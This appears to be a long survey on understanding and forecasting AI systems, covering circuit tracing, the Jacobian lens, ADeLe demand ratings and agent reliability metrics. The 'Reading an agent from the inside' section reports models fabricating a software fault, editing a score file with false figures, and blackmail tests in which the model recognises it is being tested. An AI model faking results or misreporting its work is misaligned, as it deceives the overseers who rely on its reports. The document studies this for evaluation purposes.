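Lindsey and colleagues used *circuit tracing*, which follows the steps behind one output at a time, because nobody can write out a large language model's whole computation in a few formulas. They trained a substitute model that imitates Claude 3.5 Haiku but replaces its hard-to-read neurons with 30 million features. People label a feature by looking at texts that activate it. For a given prompt, a program then graphs which features influenced which others on the way to the next word. The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested its main findings by intervening in the original model.

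For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows two main parallel paths. One uses the numbers' approximate sizes and produces an estimate near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to "ends in 5". Combining the two results gives 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the graph contained no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and learned to explain addition through separate processes, and that its explanations imitate those in its training data. Hint experiments can reveal that an explanation has left something out, but here the researchers could also describe the omitted method.

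An evaluator who knows the method can guess which mistakes to expect. If the rough estimate for 36 + 59 came out below 90, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is also the wrong answer a solver would get by not carrying. The evaluator could look for errors of exactly ten on sums where the rough estimate is likely to be poor.

The last-digit feature also appears in text that doesn't look like arithmetic, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year. Adding 36 to 1959 gives 1995, and the feature for 6 plus 9 was active. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. This is good evidence that the model reuses the same arithmetic in different contexts and hasn't just memorised sums written with a plus sign.

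### Planning a rhyme

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line of verse ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Because a language model writes one word at a time, the researchers had expected it to start the line without a plan and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end.

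When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model rewrote the line so that it led naturally to "habit". Changing the planned word at other positions had no effect. They also inserted "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

A probe could have found "rabbit" at the line break without showing that the model was planning. The interventions are much stronger evidence of planning, because they changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself. But the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not always plan, or the substitute may lack features for some words.

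### Looking ahead in chess

Chess is a harder test because a good move may depend on several later ones. Leela Chess Zero normally searches through possible continuations, but its neural network can propose a move from a single pass over the current board. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) investigates whether that single pass involves looking ahead. It uses tactical puzzles that have one clearly best line of play and are hard to judge without considering later moves.

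Their main method was *activation patching*, which copies activations from a run on one position into a run on another. If this changes the network's chosen move, the copied activations affected the choice. Activations on the squares where later moves of the solution would land had unusually large effects. The researchers also disabled the attention heads that seemed to carry information between present and future moves. A probe could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. The probe might have computed some of those moves itself, so the two interventions are more important evidence.

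Jenner and colleagues did not identify the exact algorithm, and they followed only one line of play in each puzzle. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the work and found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also processes alternative lines, though how it looks ahead varies greatly between positions.

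But the network may not play the move it finds by looking ahead. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) studies "forgotten" puzzles, where the right move appears partway through the network but the network outputs a different one. It attributes these failures to learned preferences that override the look-ahead. An evaluator who had found only the look-ahead circuit would have expected the network to solve these puzzles. So finding a real circuit that matters in many cases may not be enough to predict what the network does in a new one.

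*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2025) used people to test whether features taken from a chess network contain anything useful. The network, AlphaZero, learned chess only by playing against itself. The researchers searched its activations for directions that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept only concepts that a weaker network could learn and that were more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

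Four top grandmasters first tried positions that illustrated these concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's choices and tried new positions, and all four improved. If each had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. The improvement could also have come from practising on unusual positions rather than from learning the extracted concepts. A comparison group that practised on equally difficult positions chosen another way would help separate these explanations.

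### A "global workspace" in Claude

Circuit tracing takes a lot of work for each prompt. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced a cheaper tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. It lists the words that a model's activations make it more likely to say, now or later. The researchers measured how small changes to an intermediate layer h affect the final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. Apart from some rescaling, the lens is

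word scores = W · J · h

where W is the model's ordinary conversion from its final layer to words.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this kind, a similar swap produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

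The pattern for "spider" might have contained some of the pattern for "8", so the researchers compared swapping the intermediate word with swapping the answer itself. The intermediate swap took effect earlier, by about 17% of the network's depth, which suggests that the model first identified the animal and then used it to find the number.

The patterns that the lens picks out account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's activations, but they seem to affect its answers far more than that share suggests. The researchers located intermediate concepts without the lens and split each into a part that the lens could read and a larger remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 questions, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when they stopped the remainder from influencing the readable part.

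A test with Spanish passages shows that finding information inside a model doesn't prove the model is using it for a given task. The lens displayed the word "Spanish" whether the model was naming the language, naming an author who wrote in it or continuing the text. After the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French", the model said that the language was French and named Victor Hugo as the author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish.

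Gurnee and colleagues compare these patterns to the *global workspace*, a theory from neuroscience in which a small amount of information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. They don't claim that the model reproduces the brain's architecture. Dehaene and Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, commented on the work at Anthropic's invitation in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), and the paper changed during the exchange, partly in response to their questions. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work neither shows nor rules out subjective experience, but evaluators can use the lens without settling that question.

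The theory predicts that suppressing these patterns will damage flexible reasoning more than routine processing. With the patterns suppressed, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as before on multiple-choice exams and on finding answers in a text. It did much worse than an unmodified Haiku 4.5 on analogies, translation and questions with an unstated intermediate step. Anthropic says in its summary that Claude "lost its higher-order cognitive functions", which is rather too sweeping, given that its exam scores held up.

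The distinction between flexible and routine tasks is also not entirely clear. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a task could count as automatic if it doesn't need these patterns, but this would make the finding that automatic tasks don't need them true by definition. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will depend on the patterns. Making such predictions and checking them would be a better test of the theory.

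Suppression reduced the model's performance on mathematics problems less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The researchers think that writing replaces some of the internal storage the model would otherwise need. If so, a chain of thought would be more informative on problems too long for the model to solve without writing.

### Reading an agent from the inside

The same paper applies the lens to agents. In tests before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic asked the model to find a fault in an operating system's code. When it found none, it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" as the model wrote the word "add", before its text mentioned deception. In another run, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system, and the lens showed "manipulation" as the model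 typed the false figures.

These readings are striking, but the researchers already knew what the model had done. Someone searching new records would need to know how often the same words appear in honest runs. If "fake" appeared by chance in one of every 100,000 readings, reading 100,000 tokens at ten layers would produce it about ten times.

An experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 provides firmer evidence because it included an intervention. The researchers trained the model to discuss honesty whenever someone interrupted its work and asked it to reflect. They then gave it 27 long records in which an agent had fabricated a software fault, and asked for a progress summary without interrupting it. The training lowered the average dishonesty score from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing 176 word patterns related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22 but did not affect the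 untrained model. This suggests that the new patterns caused most of the improvement.

The lens can also help check whether a test is valid. In a fictional scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had a chance to blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. It never did so in 180 runs, but it often wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed patterns for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (7%).

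The original result of zero therefore depended partly on the model recognising the test. Removing these patterns may have disturbed other processing too, so the 7% isn't an estimate of what would happen outside a test. In most of the altered runs, the model still refused on ethical grounds.

### How much these methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples are successes, so they show that a mechanism exists in some cases but not how common it is.

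Reproducing a model's answer may be easier than explaining the whole model. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of the network can be enough to reconstruct the model's probabilities for the most likely next words. But people may still not understand what that part is doing.

Substitute models introduce further errors. The company Goodfire repeated the method in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, and its best substitute reached a token accuracy of 59%, in line with Anthropic's results. For a particular prompt, Lindsey and colleagues add correction terms that make up the difference between the substitute and the original. This keeps the calculation accurate, but nobody can interpret the corrections, and the important step may be inside one of them. The method also copies the original model's attention patterns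 without explaining them.

An intervention doesn't always test the graph independently. To see how one group of features affects another, the researchers sometimes hold the earlier layers fixed. Within those layers, the direct effects agree with the graph automatically, so that agreement isn't evidence that the graph is right. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output, such as the switch from Austin to Sacramento.

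A fair objection is that a researcher who searches a large graph for a sensible story will often find one. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels before running the interventions, which helps, but they did not register their hypotheses in advance or compare methods blindly. Their main defence is that exploration finds mechanisms nobody would have thought to test. For example, they had expected the model to improvise its rhymes, but found that it planned them. A probe for planned words would have been simpler, but someone would first have had to suspect planning.

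This is a good reason to use the method for discovery, but a much weaker reason to trust a search that finds nothing. The method fails on most prompts, so, like a monitor that often misses sabotage, it gives little reassurance when it finds no problems. Lindsey and colleagues warn that a failure to find problems would be only modest evidence of safety.

The J-lens has different limitations. It reads single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. It can show "spider" and "legs" together without showing how the model relates them, and some of its readings make no sense to people. Gurnee and colleagues also warn that misbehaviour a model has practised enough might not use the patterns the lens can read.

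Open-ended work adds a problem of scale. A circuit-tracing graph explains one output token, and an experienced researcher usually needs an hour or two to understand it. At one hour per token, a million-token record would take about 500 years of full-time work, and many of the Hugging Face records were longer. The J-lens is fast enough to run on a whole record, but it produces lists of words that someone still has to connect. For example, an agent may make a decision on the third day because of something in a file it wrote two days earlier.

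Auditors can use the execution record to choose a few moments, such as a sudden change of plan or an unexpectedly good result, and examine the network's activations there. This would have worked for the agent that inserted a fake fault, because the edit appeared in the record. It wouldn't help with a decision that left nothing unusual in the record.

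## Forecasting which tasks a system will solve

*Predictability* is the degree to which someone can foresee whether a system will succeed or fail on a particular task. For example, a passenger about to cross foggy mountains in a self-driving car needs to know whether it will get her across, but not how its network turns camera images into steering. Two systems with the same average score can differ widely in predictability, because one may fail in recognisable conditions and the other almost anywhere.

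### The same average with different failures

Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable artificial intelligence*, imagine six self-driving systems, each with an average success of 62.5%. One system's success depends on how winding the road is, another's on the fog, and two depend on both. A passenger with a map and a weather report could forecast fairly well when these four would succeed. The other two fail in patterns with no simple relation to bends or fog.

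The *Brier score* measures how good such forecasts are. It is the average of (p − v)², where p is the forecast probability of success and v is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A system's unpredictability U is the lowest average that any forecaster in a chosen family can reach:

U = min E[(p − v)²]

Predictability depends on what the forecaster knows as well as on the system. Suppose one car always arrives on straight roads and never on winding ones, and 62.5% of trips use straight roads. A forecaster who knows which kind of road each trip uses scores a perfect 0. If another car arrives at random on 62.5% of trips, the best forecast is 0.625 every time, which scores 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.234. A forecaster who knows only whether each trip is foggy can do no better than 0.234 with the first car either, assuming that fog and bends are unrelated.

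A system that always fails is perfectly predictable, so nobody should choose a system on predictability alone. A high share of correct forecasts can also mean little. Zhou, Casares and colleagues give the example of a program that sends each complaint to one of five departments at random. They define predictability as the share of correct forecasts about whether the program is right. Their table puts it at 0.20, but by that definition it should be at least 0.80. Anyone who always predicts a mistake will be right four times in five, without being able to identify any complaint that will reach the right department.

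Forecasts let people restrict a system to its *valid operating range*, the conditions in which they can reliably expect it to work. An earlier version of the paper, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defines this range as the largest set of cases in which average success is at least ω and the forecasting error is at most σ. Suppose a car completes 590 of 600 trips on straight roads and 35 of 400 on winding ones. It completes 62.5% of all trips, but if it refused winding roads, it would complete 98% of the trips it accepted. It would also refuse 400 trips, 35 of which would have gone well.

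A weakness of this definition is that an average can also hide failures inside the range. With ω at 95%, the largest qualifying set would contain all 600 straight trips and 23 winding ones, although the car fails on more than 90% of winding trips. The 2026 paper also sets out a safer rule, which accepts a trip only if its own forecast reaches a threshold.

### Ability and difficulty

Bends and fog are specific to driving. *Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for human tests, offers a more general forecast by giving each test taker an ability θ and each question a difficulty b. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

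P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

A system with an ability of 1 has an 88% chance of solving a question of difficulty −1, a 50% chance at difficulty 1, and a 12% chance at difficulty 3. These chances depend only on the gap between ability and difficulty. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) starts from a common extension that multiplies the gap by a number a, which measures how sharply the question separates strong from weak test takers. With a gap of 1, the chance of success is 73% if a is 1 and 95% if a is 3.

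Nobody can observe θ or b directly, so statisticians estimate both from a table of which test takers solved which questions. The estimates therefore depend on which test takers and questions the table includes. If half of a group with average ability 0 solves a question, its difficulty is 0. If researchers instead test a group that is two units stronger and set that group's average to 0, the same question gets a difficulty of −2. Researchers can correct for this shift by including some systems in both groups.

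Changes in what the systems are good at are harder to correct for. For models with broad knowledge and poor arithmetic, a long multiplication may be harder than a question about the Thirty Years' War, while for models trained heavily on mathematics it may be easier, so no single difficulty rating is right for both groups. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) points out that this rarely matters for human populations because they are stable enough, but that two statistical analyses of language models, published months apart, found different underlying abilities.

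Forecasting exposes another gap. In the standard method, a question has no difficulty until someone has tried it, so the formula can't say anything about a new one. (Ríos-García and colleagues used the theory to separate knowledge from reasoning in three models, which is a different purpose.)

### Rating the question instead of the test takers

Zhou and colleagues get around this by estimating difficulty from the text of the question. Their method, ADeLe (short for "annotated demand levels"), has five steps:

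1. Write the scales. Eighteen rubrics describe how much a question demands, from level 0 to level 5+. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual the question is and how long it takes. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 10^(L−1) can answer a question at level L, which means one in 1,000 at level 4.
2. Rate the questions. GPT-4o reads each question alongside each rubric and assigns a level. A nineteenth number records how hard the answer is to guess, such as 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.
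3. Draw a success curve. The evaluator runs the system on every question and works out its success rate at each level of a scale. For level 3 in natural science, only questions with no other demand above 3 count, so that some other difficulty is less likely to be the reason for a failure.
4. Read off the ability. A smooth falling curve goes through these rates, and the system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B in natural science, this was 4.3.
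5. Train an *assessor*, a separate program that takes the 19 numbers for a question and predicts whether this particular system will get it right.

An ability measured this way changes much less than an average score when the mix of questions changes. Llama-3.1-405B correctly answered 62% of the natural-science questions used for its curve. Adding hundreds of copies of the level-5 questions would lower that average to below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3. The largest maze size in Burden's example is similarly stable.

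The scales are less absolute at the top. Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary result of zero success at level 20, with half of the total weight in the fit, so that every curve eventually falls. Strong models still solve a fair share of level-5 questions, so an ability score above 5 depends partly on this assumption.

### How good the forecasts were

*Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*. The 2025 preprint reports results for 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. The assessor was a *random forest*, a standard method that combines the predictions of many decision trees.

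Zhou and colleagues compared it with two forecasters that used the text of a question directly. One was a random forest given the average of the question's *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. The other was a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained to predict success from the full text. They also considered forecasting the system's average score for every question.

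The table gives two measures of forecast quality, averaged over the 15 models with more weight on the more accurate ones. AUROC comes first, and calibration error follows in brackets. *AUROC* is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the system solved than to a randomly chosen one it failed. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does forecasting the average every time. *Calibration error* is the typical gap between the forecast chance of success and the share of questions solved. It is zero if the system solves 70% of the questions with a forecast of 70%, and likewise at every other level.

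| What the forecaster had not seen | Demand levels | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.84 (0.04) |
| Any question from the task | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.79 (0.08) |
| Any question from the benchmark | 0.75 (0.04) | 0.48 (0.11) | 0.69 (0.12) |

When the new questions resembled old ones, predictions based on demand levels were no better than the trained Llama's at separating successes from failures, but their probabilities were more accurate. Once the ratings existed, training on demand levels took about four seconds per model on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for Llama. The advantage of using demand levels grew on unfamiliar benchmarks, where predictions based on word embeddings were slightly worse than guessing.

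An AUROC of 0.75 is useful but not very high. Given one question that a model solved and one that it failed, the assessor would rank them the wrong way round a quarter of the time. That is good enough for choosing the cheaper of two models for routine questions, but it would be a poor basis for letting a system act alone where one failure is disastrous.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the organisations behind the study, claims that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This appears to be the preprint's AUROC for those models (0.88 and 0.87), which isn't the share of correct forecasts. OpenAI's o1 answered 84% of the questions correctly, so someone who predicted success every time would have been right 84% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.5. Those scores for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B also come from the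 easiest of the three tests. On unfamiliar benchmarks they were 0.83 and 0.82.

### What the ratings showed about benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues use the same ratings to check whether a benchmark tests what its designers say it tests, by looking for two faults. A benchmark lacks *sensitivity* if it doesn't cover a wide range of levels of the ability it is supposed to measure, and it lacks *specificity* if it also makes substantial demands on other abilities.

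A set of civil service examination questions meant to test logical reasoning also made considerable demands on nearly every other scale, so a low score could come from weak logic or from weakness in another ability. Three benchmarks of reasoning about time (TempReason, TimeDial and TimeQA) covered only a narrow range of difficulty, so their scores would do little to distinguish a good system from a very good one. Few questions in the collection needed much spatial reasoning or understanding of other people's beliefs.

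These faults may explain some disputes over whether models can reason. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another because the second is much more demanding. Researchers using different tests would then reach opposite conclusions about it.

The ratings also help distinguish kinds of progress. In the preprint, scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size, while models that write out long reasoning did better on questions about logic, quantities and, more surprisingly, what other people think. The last result is based on only about 300 questions.

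### Larger and newer models

In 2024, several of the same researchers published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* in *Nature*. Zhou and colleagues cite it to support the observation that a model may solve very hard college mathematics and still fail at some basic arithmetic. Such failures are awkward for users, who would reasonably assume that anyone who can do the mathematics can also do the arithmetic.

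In the later results, larger models were not always less predictable. Among Meta's models, AUROC on unfamiliar benchmarks rose from 0.72 for the version with one billion parameters (adjustable internal values) to 0.82 for the one with 405 billion. This doesn't show that users found the larger model easier to judge, because an assessor with 19 ratings may predict failures that would surprise a person.

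The models that write out long reasoning were harder to forecast on unfamiliar benchmarks. The December 2024 version of OpenAI's o1 solved more of the questions than the May 2024 version of GPT-4o (84% against 71%), but forecasts of its results on unfamiliar benchmarks had an AUROC of 0.71, against 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the collection had too few questions hard enough to make the best models fail. If most of o1's failures came from slips or faulty answer keys instead of high demands, ratings of demand would do little to predict them.

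Whether o1 was less predictable than GPT-4o depends on the measure. Someone who forecast each model's average success rate for every question would have a Brier score of 0.13 for o1 and 0.20 for GPT-4o, because o1 failed less often. By that measure o1 was easier to forecast, although its failures were harder to pick out. A user who wants few surprises might therefore prefer o1, but it might not suit someone who has to catch every failure in advance.

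The 15 models in the preprint all date from early 2025 or before. Microsoft's later summary reports that GPT-5 also improved on standard models, but that performance still declined as demands rose. Neither source shows whether assessors can forecast the failures of the much stronger models of 2026. Testing that would require harder questions than those in the 2025 collection.

### From abilities to tendencies

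A system may fail at a task it is able to do. For example, a system with excellent general knowledge will still give wrong answers if it never admits that it doesn't know something. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues call such a tendency a *propensity*, and argue that modelling it requires a different formula from modelling an ability. In item response theory, more ability never lowers the predicted chance of success, but a system can have too much caution as well as too little.

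One of their examples is a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so a system that should maximise its expected winnings ought to take the middle option. A very cautious system takes the $10 and a reckless one goes for the $500. Success requires a degree of caution within an *ideal band*, with a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂:

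P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Here θ is the system's propensity, a sets how steep the edges of the band are, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) is the same curve as before. The first σ is small when the system has too little of the propensity, and the second is small when it has too much. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues choose A so that P reaches 1 in the middle of the band, and they make the edges of narrow bands steeper so that P stays near one half at the limits. If b₂ is infinite, the system can never have too much of the propensity, and the formula becomes the ordinary one for ability.

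The width of the band depends on the task. For example, a system that prefers red to blue may have to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100, even a slight preference for red makes it choose the wrong pot when the blue one holds $101, but only a strong preference does when the blue one holds $200. GPT-4.1 estimated the limits of such bands using rubrics for four propensities: preference for a colour, risk aversion, extraversion, and willingness to answer questions beyond one's knowledge.

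The researchers pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other and tested the effect. They report that a propensity estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-back tasks, and that combining abilities and propensities gave better forecasts than using either alone. The new test questions were deliberately easy and had three options, so that lack of ability would not hide the tendency. This is a sensible way to measure a tendency, but it doesn't show whether a model that picks the cautious option in a quiz will also be cautious on the third day of a research project. The formula also requires someone to decide what counts as success, which can depend on circumstances, since a person who urgently needs $10 isn't making a mistake by taking it.

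### Rating a problem nobody has solved

ADeLe depends on a rater judging from a question what answering it will take. This is reasonable for an exam question, but much less so for "Why did the fish in this lake die?" If a factory reported a spill that morning, finding the answer takes one phone call. If the cause was a rare toxin that broke down within days, it may take specialist chemistry and a careful argument from indirect evidence, so the rater would have to know the answer to assign the right level.

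The same difficulty arises in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture can be stated with school arithmetic, and a rater knows it is hard mainly because people have failed to prove it for centuries. The rater would not have that evidence for a new conjecture. Rating both at level 5+ would also be of little help, since that level covers everything from a graduate exam to problems no one has solved. Zhou and colleagues propose a further rubric to divide the top level, but it would not show the rater where each unsolved problem belongs.

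Zhou and colleagues tested ADeLe only on tasks with an objective right answer. They left out tasks that have several valid answers or need long written ones, because automatic graders can't mark them reliably. Their good results on unfamiliar benchmarks therefore show that the scales carry over from one set of exam-like questions to another.

An evaluator could instead rate the parts of an open-ended problem, such as designing a sampling plan or reading a laboratory report. This would help identify a system that can't do one of them. But choosing the parts is a large part of solving the problem, and an agent that excels at every part may still fail, for example by sampling the wrong end of a lake.

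### Whether GPT-4o's ratings are sound

To check GPT-4o's ratings, five people rated 900 questions, three per question, and then settled their larger disagreements in discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their final ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where researchers usually consider 0.7 good. The people's agreement with one another before the discussion averaged 0.83. GPT-4o therefore seems to rate ordinary questions about as well as a person using the same rubric.

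The check is weakest for hard questions. The five raters all co-wrote the study, and Zhou and colleagues say that some questions were beyond the raters' expertise. If neither the raters nor GPT-4o can solve a problem, their agreement may mean only that it looks equally hard to both.

Agreement also doesn't show that the levels mean what they are supposed to. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a well-known puzzle about false beliefs might be level 4 for understanding other minds. Sally leaves a marble in a basket, Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. Most five-year-olds get this right, yet by the study's rule of thumb only one person in 1,000 should answer a level-4 question correctly. The example is only an illustration, but it suggests that level 4 on one scale may not be comparable with level 4 on another.

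The forecasts offer some independent support for the ratings, since random ratings would not have predicted anything. However, GPT-4o rated the questions and was also the most predictable of the 15 models, so its ratings might partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o. That can't fully explain its predictability, because it was also the most predictable model for the two forecasters that did not use the ratings. A more likely cause is that the researchers removed questions on which two graders couldn't agree about GPT-4o's answer, which would have reduced the number of unclear results for that model in particular.

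Hernández-Orallo and Martínez-Plumed co-wrote the papers on predictability, ADeLe and propensities. A test by an independent group, using a different model to do the rating, would be a useful check.

### Forecasting long runs

Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that few tasks in their collection require interaction or changes of plan, so it offers little evidence about agents. Long runs are probably harder to forecast, because small errors in the estimated success rate per step compound. An agent that has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from a mistake completes 100 steps 37% of the time. At 98% per step, it does so 13% of the time. A forecaster who estimates 99% when the true rate is 98% therefore predicts a success rate almost three times too high, even though an error of one percentage point would be excellent calibration on single questions. Real agents can notice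 and correct mistakes, so this calculation underestimates their success, but the forecaster then also has to predict how often they will do so.

METR's time horizon is a forecast of this kind based only on task length. It is the length at which a model has a 50% chance of success, the same threshold that defines an ability in ADeLe. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the interval around METR's standard estimate ran from 5 to 40 hours, too wide to help an evaluator much in predicting whether the model would finish a particular 20-hour task.

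The forecast also applies only to the harness used in the tests. An assessor trained on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 results with the Standard harness would have predicted many failures that never happened with the Provider Adapter.

Revising the forecast during a run may be more practical. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* distinguishes forecasters that work before a system starts from those that also use its output. In the lake investigation, the first water samples would be a much better guide to the remaining work than the original question. An agent's confidence in its own success could be another input. A forecast made on the second day can't recover the resources used on the first, but it may still leave time for someone to take over.

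### Predicting failure without explaining it

Zhou, Casares and colleagues argue that when a robot fails to deliver a parcel, the most important question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, not whether someone can explain it afterwards. That seems right for a customer deciding whether to use the robot. But an engineer who wants to repair it needs an explanation, which a good forecast doesn't necessarily provide.

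Zhou and colleagues claim that ADeLe can both predict whether a system will fail a question and explain why. If a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, they predict failure and attribute it to the second ability, which is two levels too low. This is more informative than a probability alone because an evaluator can see which ability to improve or which part of the question to simplify.

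But the demands tend to rise and fall together. Ratings on the learning and abstraction scale, for instance, had correlations above 0.8 with ratings on two other scales. When a question rates high on all three, any of them could explain a failure. Zhou and colleagues also found that an assessor with only six of the scales did about as well as one with all of them. This makes forecasting easier, but it also means that accurate forecasts don't confirm that the system has 18 separate abilities, or that the one with the biggest shortfall caused the failure.

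Researchers can also explain how a system solves a task without being able to predict when it will learn to solve it. Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network adds, but couldn't predict when in training it would start getting new sums right.

Evaluators could test ADeLe's explanations by changing one demand of a task at a time. Suppose a model fails a set of questions and its profile attributes the failures to weak quantitative reasoning. An evaluator could rewrite the questions with easier numbers, keeping the logic and background knowledge the same. If the model then succeeds, but still fails when only the logic is made easier, the explanation is probably right. If both changes help equally, the profile may still be good for predicting failures, but improving only the model's arithmetic could help less than expected.

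## Repeating runs to measure reliability

An agent can solve a task in one run and fail at the same task in the next. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, give the example of an airline's agent that approves a refund on three attempts and refuses it on two, given the same request and policy each time. The airline couldn't tell from an average success rate over many requests whether its agent has this problem.

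### Four dimensions from safety engineering

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers judge aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and industrial plants, and found four concerns that recur under different names:

- *Consistency* is whether a system behaves the same way under the same conditions. US regulators require flight-critical software to run deterministically.
- *Robustness* is whether it keeps working when conditions change. Aviation tests expose sensors to extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration.
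- *Predictability* is whether it can recognise when it is likely to fail. Many safety systems switch to a restricted mode when uncertainty becomes too great.
- *Safety* is how much harm its failures do. Aviation aims for less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Predictability here concerns the agent's own confidence, not the forecasts of an outside assessor.

Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues don't estimate that probability, because nobody has settled what counts as failure for an agent or which tasks and conditions it will face. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) are stricter, arguing in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim means nothing without a definition of failure, a range of operating conditions and documented evidence.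 They count a right answer from unsound reasoning as a failure, and a request for help as a success if the agent asks because it has noticed that its evidence is incomplete. A benchmark that checks only final answers would score both cases the opposite way.

### Two agents that each solve 60%

To measure outcome consistency, evaluators run every task several times and work out the share of runs that succeed. With T tasks and a success share of pₜ on task t, the formula is

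C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if exactly half succeed.

Suppose agent A always solves the same six of ten tasks, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving each of the ten. For A, every pₜ is 1 or 0, so every task contributes 1. For B, every task contributes (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
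| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| pass^5 | 0.60 | 0.08 |

Someone who uses A can find the four tasks it fails and give them to a person. No task is safe to delegate to B, because it may fail any of them. But if failures are easy to spot and attempts are easy to repeat, B is the better agent, because five attempts give it a 99% chance of solving each of the ten tasks, while A will never solve the four it fails.

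The 0.04 assumes that we know B's true success rate. Five actual runs would give B about 0.23 on average, because some tasks would come out the same way every time by luck. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the researchers publish their scores, explains that the formula is meant to describe the observed runs, not to estimate an underlying rate. It also reports a correction to an earlier version of the formula, which gave zero to every task with mixed results. Four successes out of five now score 0.36, and three score 0.04.

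An agent can also get a consistency of 1 by failing every task in every run. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by sorting tasks into those an agent solves in every run, in some runs and in none. A would solve six tasks in every run and four in none, while B would solve about nine of its ten tasks in only some runs.

### Comparing the steps of two runs

An auditor may also want an agent to take similar steps each time it does a task. Rabanser and colleagues compare the steps of every pair of runs on a task in two ways. According to Princeton's *Methodology* page, the comparison includes only successful runs, since failed runs may differ for unrelated reasons.

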